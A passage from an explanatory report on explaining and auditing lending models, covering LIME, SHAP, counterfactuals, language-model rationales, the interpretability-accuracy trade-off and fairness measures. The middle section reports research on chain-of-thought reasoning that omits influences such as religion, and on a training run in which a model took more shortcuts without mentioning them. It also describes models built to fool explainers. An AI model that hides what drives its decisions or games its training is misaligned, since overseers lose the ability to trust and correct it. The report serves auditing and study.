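LIME fits a simple model around one case. For the refused applicant, the software generates many altered copies of his application, with a higher income here or a shorter loan there, and collects the black box's score for each. It then fits a linear model to those scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble him. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the quantity that the method minimises as:

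Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

In this formula, f is the black box, g is the simple model, x′ is an altered copy, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The result might be that, for applicants much like him, each extra €100 of monthly income raises the chance of approval by three percentage points. This helps a caseworker decide what to check first.

The simple model may fit the black box badly even near the case it explains. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured the fit of LIME explanations with R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the simple model reproduces. The median was 0.545, little more than half, and about a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. LIME software can report R² for each case, and a caseworker should see it beside the explanation.

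Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP is a family of methods that applies them to a model's inputs. Suppose the bank's model gives an average applicant a 0.60 chance of approval. For one applicant, knowing only his good income raises the figure to 0.70, knowing only his clean payment record raises it to 0.75, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. The amount each fact contributes depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

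| Order | Income adds | Payment record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Payment record first | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.175 |

The two averages add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.60 and 0.90. On its own, one fact adds 0.10 and the other adds 0.15. The remaining 0.05 arises only when the two are combined, and the method splits it equally between them.

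To calculate a result "knowing only" some of an applicant's details, the software has to fill in the rest, because the model cannot run with blank fields. It fills each gap with values from a sample of other applicants and averages the results. If the bank draws that sample only from approved customers, the baseline rises and the contributions change, even for the same applicant and model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore treat the choice of comparison group as part of the question that the explanation answers. The number of combinations in the exact calculation also grows quickly as inputs are added. With 16 inputs, there are 32,768 combinations for each input, so most software uses a random selection of them.

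A contribution of 0.125 from income means that income moved this score 0.125 away from the average. Applicants can easily misread it as showing how much more they would have to earn to get the loan.

### The smallest change that would alter the result

A counterfactual explanation gives that missing figure by stating that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of €1,900. Software finds the figure by trying altered versions of the application until it reaches the smallest change that reverses the result. The bank can easily check the statement by entering the altered application. The Court of Justice suggested a similar kind of explanation in the phone contract case.

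But several changes would usually work. Under the points score above, the applicant would also reach 65 by staying with the bank for another year or by paying off his other debts. Which change counts as smallest depends on how the software weighs €500 a month against a year of waiting. Unless someone rules out impossible changes, the software may suggest one the applicant can't make, such as being ten years younger. All these statements can be true, so an organisation can choose the one least embarrassing to it.

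*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tested DiCE, a program that generates varied counterfactuals, alongside LIME, SHAP and a method that produced random explanations. DiCE's stability was close to the random method's. The test measured how consistently each method ranks inputs, so the result is evidence against using counterfactuals to decide which input mattered most. The result matters less for a single counterfactual that the bank has checked and included in a refusal letter. Garouani and colleagues add that counterfactuals do little to help developers repair a model. The applicant also would not learn from his letter that someone in group A with the same record needed only €1,700.

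### Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

Staff cannot judge faithfulness by whether an explanation sounds right. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge, and an experienced caseworker may do the same.

One better test is to change the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes more than it does when an unranked input is changed. Another is to run the method on a model whose rule the tester has written. If that model decides on income alone and the explanation ranks loan length first, the method has failed. Suppliers may instead point out that SHAP contributions always add up to the model's output. In the 3,240 explanations examined in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the sums were correct to within a rounding error, but only because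 the method forces them to be, so they don't show that the explanation would be the same if the method were run again.

Running the same explanation method twice can give entirely different reasons for the same decision. Hwang and colleagues used SHAP to explain why a model trained on German credit data had confidently refused a loan. In one run, the three leading factors were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run on the same model and applicant, they were savings, current account status and credit history. An applicant who received the first list might ask for a smaller loan, while one who received the second might build up savings.

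A supplier could make the output repeatable by fixing the software's random choices, but this would only hide the problem. Running the explanation several times and comparing the results is more informative. In one of the team's set-ups, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or just under ten seconds each. At that rate, five runs for each of the bank's 2,960 refusals would take about 40 hours of computing a year. If the runs disagree, the caseworker should not present any one list as the reason. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the explanation is accurate either. Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the comparison group into a few typical applicants made the runs more alike, but could move the explanation far from the one based on the full data.

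Studies disagree about which method is more stable, partly because they vary different things. SHAP generally did better than LIME in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* grouped numbers into bands, as a bank might with income, and found that the typical contribution shifted by 0.020 under SHAP but only 0.007 under LIME. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), both fell below the study's robustness threshold of 0.50 on two financial datasets. DeepLIFT, which uses the internal structure of a neural network, did better, which is a practical reason to get more than outside access to a model.

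The stability of an explanation also depends on the model being explained. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), LIME explanations on German credit data scored 0.79 for stability with one type of tree-based model and 0.64 with another. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest inputs tended to keep their rank from model to model, while the others changed rank. This would support giving only the leading reason in refusal letters, but Hwang and colleagues found that even the leading reason changed between runs. Because the results are mixed, a bank has to test the method on its own model and applicants.

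Different methods can also give different explanations of the same case. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on 32,581 loan applications and explained it with both LIME and SHAP. The two lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The methods agreed only weakly on the order.

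*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found such conflicts across six methods, eight models and four datasets. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work. In 86% of the responses to a related online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. A bank can at least choose its method and settings before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most convenient reason afterwards.

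### Explanations that hide discrimination

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit these methods. Using data on criminal defendants, local crime and German loans, they built models that decided purely by race or gender. For most of the people tested, standard LIME and SHAP explanations ranked a harmless input as most important. This works because both methods test the model on artificial cases, which a model can treat differently from real ones. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the result and found that some combinations of the two methods detect the bias much better, but a buyer would still need to know which combination to use.

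Discrimination can stay hidden even when nobody is trying to hide it. If the bank's model uses postcodes but has no field for ethnic origin, an explanation may correctly list the postcode without anyone realising that it stands in for ethnicity. An explanation can therefore give grounds for suspicion, but it cannot show that a model is free of discrimination. The results of real decisions are harder to disguise. A loan model that decided by gender alone would approve everyone of one sex and nobody of the other, and counting the approvals for each sex would reveal this.

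### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write fluent reasons for any decision, but those reasons are also an output and can be wrong in the same way as a score.

Some organisations use a language model only to turn another model's SHAP or LIME figures into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four leading factors in a credit assessment and instructed it to describe how they affected the risk. In the case they audited, the text presented three of the four factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. One case does not give an error rate, and the language model was tiny by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters. A larger one would probably copy the figures more reliably. Whichever model writes the text, a program or a caseworker can easily compare each factor and its direction with the original figures before the letter goes out.

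In other systems, the language model makes the recommendation itself and first writes out its reasoning, which developers call a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes this as the model showing its working. The text can leave out things that affected the answer, so it may be an incomplete record of how the model reached it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 artificial loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in a single respect and looked for cases where the decision changed. They counted an influence as hidden if the model cited it in no more than 30% of those cases. In one pair, a sentence about the applicant's religion turned a refusal into an approval. The model never cited religion,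 but treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other.

Across all 2,500 applications, that model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its written reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models favoured women in lending, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. The effects are small, the applications were artificial, and newer models have replaced those tested. Some altered versions of the applications may also have changed more than the intended trait. Even so, a caseworker who read only the written reasoning would have found nothing to object to.

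Other evidence is more favourable to written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X, and counted how often they argued for "yes" both times or "no" both times. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the belief that such reasoning is often unfaithful.

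The task may partly explain the difference. A model that cannot solve a hard problem without writing out the steps has to show much of the reasoning it actually uses. A yes-or-no loan decision needs no such steps, so the text can more easily be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. The more favourable findings are therefore a poor guide to explanations of lending decisions.

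Training can make a model's written reasons even less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on a model for which the company also reported a training accident, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without properly doing the task) reached a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

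This was one small run that did not involve loans. But the bank could create a similar pressure if it asked its supplier to train the system not to mention religion in its rationales. Religion might then still influence the system's decisions without appearing in its explanations.

A deployer can still ask for evidence that does not depend on the model's explanation of its own decision. Source citations link each factual statement to a document, so the caseworker can open the bank statement and check whether it shows an income of €1,400. The citation can confirm the income, but not that the model based its decision on it. Logs should preserve the application as the model received it, the instructions, the documents it retrieved, the model version and the output. With these, someone can reconstruct a disputed case and run it again.

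Tests with altered inputs come closest to showing what drove the decision. The bank takes past applications, changes one trait in each, and counts how many decisions change in either direction. A gap of 3.7 percentage points in approval rates over 2,500 applications means about 93 more approvals for one version than for the other. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, the bank should also run unaltered applications twice to see how many decisions change by chance.

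These tests find only the influences that someone thinks to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model propose possible influences, and that is how they found the formal tone. To check their method, they planted biases in a model and instructed it not to mention them in its reasoning. The method found 85% of these biases. If the bank wants reasons it can rely on without such tests, it can use the language model only to read documents and base the recommendation on a points score. The caseworker then only has to check that the language model copied the income correctly.

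## Does requiring explainability cost accuracy?

A points score gives the bank reasons it can rely on, but it may lead to more wrong decisions than a black-box model. Researchers disagree about how often interpretability reduces accuracy. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes practitioners who hesitate to give up a black box's accuracy and prefer to explain its outputs afterwards. The argument for their view is that a model restricted to a simple form can't capture every pattern in the data, so one that is free to take any form should predict better.

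Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a prominent critic of the view that explainability costs accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and her colleagues argue that most methods predict about equally well on structured data, which are tables where each column, such as age or income, is informative by itself. They also argue that developers find more faults in a model they can understand, so the finished system may be more accurate. One of their examples is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require over 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected its results, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a decision tree with a couple of inputs.

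The two sides partly agree. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey with a well-known diagram of the trade-off, calls that diagram tentative and warns that complex models are not necessarily more accurate. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) add the difficulty, raised by critics of the trade-off, that nobody has an objective measure of interpretability.

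### Why many models can be almost equally accurate

Rudin's argument depends on many models having nearly the same error. Researchers call this group a Rashomon set. If the best available model has error L, the set contains every model of the kinds under consideration whose error is at most L + ε, where ε is the small increase in error the user will accept.

Such sets exist because the data leave many cases unsettled. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants each have a 52% chance of repaying, based on the available data. A model that approves them all will be right about 520 of them, and one that declines them all will be right about 480. The two models disagree about 1,000 people, but their overall accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points. Each of the countless other ways to divide these applicants gives another model with nearly the same accuracy. Overlapping inputs, such as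 income and rent, allow still more models.

Rudin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a large set of similarly accurate models is more likely to contain an interpretable one, though it may not. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), complex models can be more accurate when the underlying pattern is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it. Loan repayment depends partly on events after the decision, such as illness or losing a job, which cannot be known from the application, so it is a promising case for Rudin's argument.

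### Comparisons on structured data

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model, which add up one curve per input, with seven common machine-learning models. They tuned every model's settings and carried out 68,500 model runs on twenty structured datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off on such data. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but there could still be a small average gap. Twenty datasets are also too few to rank models reliably. *OmniTabBench* (2026) drew random selections from a large collection of datasets and found that models' ranks varied drastically when the selections were small. With fewer than 50 datasets, a model that was not the best on average could come first.

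Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time. The median dataset had only 1,400 rows and seven inputs, and 70% of the networks with a reported depth had a single hidden layer, the simplest design. The review is therefore good evidence that additive models can compete with small networks, but weaker evidence that they can compete with the best black-box models.

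Results from *TabArena* (2025), a regularly updated benchmark, are less favourable to interpretable models. It gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a leading additive model, scored 1,292, while XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, scored 1,446. On the usual Elo scale, XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets.

On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 9.1% less than XGBoost. These are relative reductions in error, so for a system that is wrong in 12.8% of cases, like the bank's, the difference between the EBM and XGBoost would be less than one percentage point if it carried over to plain accuracy.

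Black boxes have improved since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces TabArena's October 2026 ranking of 99 methods. The leaders are now models trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, which can make predictions for a new table without retraining. XGBoost's average gap to the best method has nearly doubled, to 17.8%, while TabFM, one of the new models, has a gap of 6.6%. An interpretable model that matched XGBoost in an older study may therefore be well behind the best black box today.

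TabFM leads XGBoost by 422 Elo points on TabArena but by only about 160 on BeyondArena, a collection of 142 datasets. Some of BeyondArena's tests use data from later periods or unfamiliar groups. Those tests are closer to the bank's task of scoring next year's applicants with a model built on past ones.

Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and missed cases. The interpretable models here are logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and decision trees.

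| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Phases of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Type of forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |

On the credit data, logistic regression came close to XGBoost and beat another black box, a random forest, which scored 0.657. On the forest cover data, it scored only about half as high as XGBoost, so structured data alone do not guarantee a small gap. A decision tree closed most of the gap on forest cover but did worse than logistic regression on credit, so a bank that tried only one interpretable model could overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by requiring interpretability.

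Elhadri and colleagues also built a neural network that presents its result as a weighted sum of rules. It scored 0.634 on gestures, almost the same as XGBoost. They call it fully interpretable, but following one of its credit decisions means reading 19 rules on average, which few caseworkers would have time to do.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran sixteen methods on 216 datasets. All sixteen are interpretable, so the study can help a buyer choose among interpretable models but can't show what the buyer loses by giving up a black box. Across the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, like loan repayment, the EBM had a slight advantage and a method called naive Bayes did badly, but the rest had no stable ranking. Properties like the number of rows or inputs did not reliably predict which method would win. Billa and colleagues therefore advise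 organisations to train several models and compare them.

### The price in one kind of decision

In a study of intensive care, interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than black boxes. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, used interpretable additive models to predict deaths and length of stay. These models scored 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below the best black boxes. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

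In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied donated kidneys in the United States. Transplant organisations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. Taking a hard-to-place kidney out of the queue early might save it, but this bypasses patients with higher priority. The team assigned a penalty of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue and 0.5 to needlessly removing an easy one. If p is the chance that a patient accepts the kidney within 100 offers, the average penalty is 1 − p for leaving it in the queue and 0.5p for removing it. These are equal at p = 2/3, so removal has the lower average penalty when p is below that cut-off.

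The team combined a decision tree with 80 rules extracted from a random forest. Each model estimated a range for p and could decide a case only if the whole range lay on one side of the cut-off. If neither could decide, or if they contradicted each other, the system deferred the case to someone else. The two interpretable models decided 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. In the study, XGBoost stood in for a human expert and decided the other 6.5%.

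The average decision cost was 0.143, which is 9.1% higher than the 0.131 for XGBoost alone. Accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 81.5%. The 9.1% slightly understates how much the rules raised the decision cost, because it includes the deferred cases, which XGBoost decided either way. For the kidneys that the rules decided, the decision cost was about 10% higher.

About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two simple models, the tree or the rule set, could decide. For another 79.4%, the two agreed, and their accuracy was 84.9% against XGBoost's 85.3%. If the system had left the 14.2% to XGBoost as well, the overall extra cost would have fallen to about 3%, but the simple models would have settled only 79.4% of cases. An organisation can therefore reduce the extra cost of interpretability by using simple rules only where the evidence for them is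 strong.

Specialists can also review 113 rules much more easily than 21,574 separate predictions, a benefit that these figures leave out. In a trial, an AI agent compared the rules with medical research and proposed reconsidering eight of them. Six concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than past refusals suggest. A model that accurately predicts past behaviour will also reproduce the mistakes in that behaviour, and those predictions count as correct in its accuracy score. The audit was exploratory, so clinicians would have to confirm its suggestions before anyone changed a rule.

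### Where the gap is large

Neural networks have a clear advantage on what Rudin and colleagues call raw data, such as images, sound and free text. A single pixel from a scanned payslip means almost nothing by itself. The model has to learn to combine thousands of pixels into edges, digits and finally an income, through many layers of calculation. A points score with a row for every pixel would be inaccurate and unreadable.

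Rudin and colleagues nevertheless maintain that interpretable neural networks can match black boxes on images, but they use "interpretable" in a weaker sense here. Such a network might show which earlier images a new one resembles, while much of the calculation behind the resemblance remains hard to follow. They call models like this partially interpretable and often prefer models whose whole calculation a person can understand. A buyer who accepts a supplier's claim of "no loss of accuracy" on images should ask whether the model is fully or only partially interpretable.

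General-purpose language models have no comparable interpretable alternative. They accept and produce almost any text, so there is no fixed list of inputs for which someone could draw curves or assign points. An organisation that needs a language model can split the work, as the bank does when a language model reads the documents and a points score makes the recommendation. The score then leaves out any information in the documents that doesn't fit its fields.

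### Other costs of interpretable models

Interpretable models can take longer to train. Billa and colleagues found that software designed to find the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree software, but they limited each final training run to five minutes, so the delay would matter little to the bank. Staff time is likely to cost more than the extra computing. According to Rudin and colleagues, developers may need several rounds with experts to settle what "interpretable" should mean for the task, and they invariably find problems in the data, which delay the launch, though fixing them also improves the model.

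Models with similar accuracy can show contradictory patterns in the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained additive models on records of defendants scored by COMPAS. Three models had similar accuracy, but one showed a strong effect of race on reoffending and another showed none. An auditor who received only the model showing no effect might conclude that race played no part, although the model could have picked up the influence of race through other inputs. Rudin's argument relies on there being many accurate models to choose from, but that choice also lets a supplier pick the most reassuring one.

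Very sparse models, which use only a few inputs, can serve rare groups badly. Chang and colleagues compared an ordinary EBM with a version that concentrated on the strongest inputs. In census data on income, the sparse version's loss, a measure of how far its predicted probabilities were from the actual outcomes, was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for people whose race was recorded as "Other". They made up only 271 of 32,561 people, so they barely affected the average. In the COMPAS data, loss rose by 0.5% overall and by 6% for the 31 Asian defendants, but fell for the 11 Native American defendants. These two groups are very small, so the census result is stronger evidence. The bank should therefore check a short points score separately for small groups.

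### Measuring the price on the bank's own cases

The published accuracy gaps vary too much for the bank to rely on one. It can measure its own by testing an interpretable model and a black box on the same past loans, using loans that weren't used to build either model. The loans should be recent, but old enough for the bank to know whether the borrowers repaid. If the bank tries several interpretable models, it should choose between them on a separate set of loans, because choosing on the test loans would make the chosen model look more accurate than it is.

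Suppose the interpretable model has an accuracy of 85% on 2,000 cases. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves the result, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. If a supplier reports 86% for a black box on 2,000 different cases, that figure has a similar standard error, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.1 points. The one-point gap is smaller than this, and could well have arisen because the supplier's cases happened to be easier.

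Testing both models on the same 2,000 cases removes that source of chance. The result might look like this:

| | Interpretable model right | Interpretable model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 1,660 | 60 | 1,720 |
| Black box wrong | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| Total | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |

The gap depends only on the 100 cases where one model is right and the other is wrong. The black box is right in 60 of these and the other model in 40. The standard error of the gap is now √(60 + 40 − 20²/2,000) / 2,000, or 0.5 points, less than half the earlier figure. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about one time in twenty. Pairing helps most when the models usually agree. If they disagreed on 300 cases and split them 160 to 140, the gap would still be one point, but its standard error would be almost 0.9 points. Measuring a smaller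 gap also takes more cases. If the models disagreed on 5% of cases, the bank would need about 8,000 cases to measure a half-point gap as reliably as it measures a one-point gap with 2,000.

One percentage point means about 100 more wrong decisions a year on 10,000 applications. To put a price on them, suppose a bad loan costs the bank €2,000 and wrongly refusing a good customer costs it €400, the same five-to-one ratio as before. The 100 disagreements might divide as follows:

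| | Bad loans approved | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Only the interpretable model wrong | 15 | 45 |
| Only the black box wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Effect of choosing the interpretable model | 5 fewer | 25 more |

If the test results held for 10,000 applications, the interpretable model would approve 25 fewer bad loans, saving €50,000, and refuse 125 more good borrowers, costing €50,000. The bank would be no worse off despite the lower accuracy. This estimate is rough because the test included only people to whom the bank had already lent.

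The bank can then add the costs that differ between the models, such as staff time. If clearer reasons saved a caseworker three minutes on each of the 2,960 refusals, the interpretable model would save about 148 hours a year. That would make it the cheaper choice for the bank, but the bank would refuse loans to 125 more people who would have repaid. Unless its caseworkers can use the explanations to find and reverse the wrong refusals, the bank has to decide whether better explanations for everyone justify those extra refusals.

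## Which fairness measure can be required, and what does it cost?

The bank must also decide how equally its model has to treat groups A and B. If a tender asks only for a "fair" system, the supplier has nothing to test, and the AI Act doesn't specify a fairness measure. Five measures are in common use, and they address different complaints about unfairness. In the formulas below, P stands for a share of people, so "P(approved given A)" is the share of group A that the system approves.

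| Measure | Formula | Complaint it answers | Loan example (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(approved given A) = P(approved given B) | "The bank turns my group down more often." | 76%, 62% |
| Disparate impact ratio | Lower approval rate ÷ higher approval rate | The same complaint, as a single number | 0.816 |
| Equalised odds | P(approved given would repay, A) = P(approved given would repay, B), and likewise for people who would not repay | "The bank makes more mistakes about my group." | 90%, 90% and 20%, 20% |
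| Predictive parity | P(would repay given approved, A) = P(would repay given approved, B) | "The bank takes bigger risks on the other group." | 94.7%, 87.1% |
| Calibration | P(would repay given score s, A) = P(would repay given score s, B), for every s | "My score means something different from theirs." | Unknown without the scores |

The bank's system meets equalised odds but fails statistical parity and predictive parity, so a supplier advertising it as fair and a critic calling it unfair would both be telling the truth.

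Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a cut-off. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose every approved applicant has a predicted chance of repayment of 70% or 90%, and both scores are accurate for both groups. If three-quarters of group A's approved applicants score 90% and three-quarters of group B's score 70%, then 85% of those approved in group A will repay, compared with 75% in group B.

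### Why the measures conflict

In each group, a share p would repay, and the bank approves a share TPR (the true-positive rate) of them. The remaining 1 − p would not repay, and the bank approves a share FPR (the false-positive rate) of those. The share of approved applicants who repay, called the positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore:

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

Dividing the good loans by the bad ones shows the role of the base rate more clearly:

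PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) · p / (1 − p)

The first factor on the right is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 in both groups. The second is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so the bank makes 18 good loans for every bad one in group A but only 6.75 in group B. This gives the 94.7% and 87.1% in the table. To reach 94.7% in group B while still approving 90% of its good borrowers, the bank would have to cut that group's false-positive rate to 7.5%. A person who would not repay would then be nearly three times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

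Statistical parity conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p, where p is the share of good borrowers in the group. If TPR − FPR is 0.7 in both groups and their base rates differ by 0.2, equal error rates leave a gap in approval rates of 0.7 × 0.2, or 14 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the system is useless because it approves good and bad borrowers equally often.

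Chouldechova derived the link between PPV and error rates during a dispute about COMPAS, the US tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ, a system that satisfies predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates. Chouldechova's formula allows an exception if the system makes no false positives, since PPV is then 100% in every group.

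*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% repay. The second is that people who would repay have the same average score, x, in both groups, and the third is that people who would not repay have the same average, y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y. This gives y = 4(1 − x) for group A and y = 1.5(1 − x) for group B. Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the three conditions can be met together only if the groups have equal base rates. The proof also applies to scores that people assign by hand, so replacing the software with caseworkers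 would not remove the conflict.

These results concern exact equality, which few organisations need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many models that roughly satisfied both predictive parity and equal error rates, even when base rates differed moderately. The result held on five real datasets. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusted model outputs to improve statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at once, with little loss of performance.

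In the loan example, a tolerance of five percentage points would let a system satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. If the system approved 15% of group B's bad borrowers instead of 20%, and nothing else changed, 90% of the group's approved applicants would repay, 4.7 points below group A's rate. But the supplier would need a system that identifies bad borrowers more accurately in group B than in group A. Group B's approval rate would also fall to 60%, widening the gap that statistical parity measures.

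### The 0.80 benchmark

That change would lower the disparate impact ratio from 0.816 to 0.789, below 0.8, the best-known benchmark. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes the US employment guideline behind this benchmark, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere.

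The benchmark is easy to check but is a poor pass mark for a loan system. The bank's ratio would drop below 0.80 if it approved 49 fewer people in group B. The result also depends on whether the bank compares approvals or refusals. Group B's approval rate is 82% of group A's, but its applicants are 58% more likely to be refused. The ratio does not depend on which applicants within each group are approved, so it would still be 0.816 if the bank chose the 2,480 people it approves from group B by lottery.

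The ratio also doesn't determine whether a lender has broken the law. In US cases about disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another, showing a gap in approval rates is only the first step. The lender can then argue that the rule serves a legitimate business need, and the applicant can respond with an alternative that serves it equally well with a smaller gap. A lender might therefore lose with a ratio of 0.85 or win with one of 0.75. The bank should treat a ratio below 0.80 as a reason to investigate.

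### The price of equal approval rates

Suppose the bank requires statistical parity and raises group B's approval rate to 76%. It must then approve 3,040 people in the group, 560 more than before. Of the 1,520 people it had declined, 240 would have repaid. If it chose the extra 560 at random from those it had declined, about 88 would repay and 472 would not.

At the earlier prices of €2,000 for a bad loan and €400 for a wrong refusal, this would cost the bank about €909,000 a year. Overall accuracy would fall from 87.2% to 83.4%. Many of the 472 borrowers would also be left with debts they could not pay.

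A good score does better than a random draw because it ranks the declined applicants. The bank can start with those just below the cut-off, who are more likely to repay than those at the bottom. With a perfect ranking, the bank would approve all 240 good borrowers, and the other 320 of the 560 loans would be bad, at a cost of €544,000. Even a perfect ranking can't avoid these bad loans, because group B has only 2,400 people who would repay and the bank would be approving 3,040.

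The first steps towards parity also cost much less than the last. With these figures, the bank breaks even on an applicant with a five-in-six chance of repaying. It loses €80 on average by approving someone with an 80% chance, and €800 by approving someone with a 50% chance. If the cut-off is near the break-even point, the bank could narrow the gap by a few percentage points at little expense.

All these figures depend on the recorded outcomes being right. The bank can only estimate whether declined applicants would have repaid, and the estimate will be least reliable for group B if past loan officers turned most of its members away. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) also stress the problem of estimating these outcomes in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. The outcomes the bank did record may also reflect its own conduct. If 200 of the 1,600 people in group B who "would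 not repay" would fail to do so only because the bank charges their group higher interest, the group's base rate on equal terms would be 65%, not 60%.

Equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration all use the recorded outcomes, so a system can pass all three tests by reproducing the bias in the records. Statistical parity doesn't use those outcomes, so it is the better check when an organisation has good reason to distrust its records.

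### Does fairness cost accuracy?

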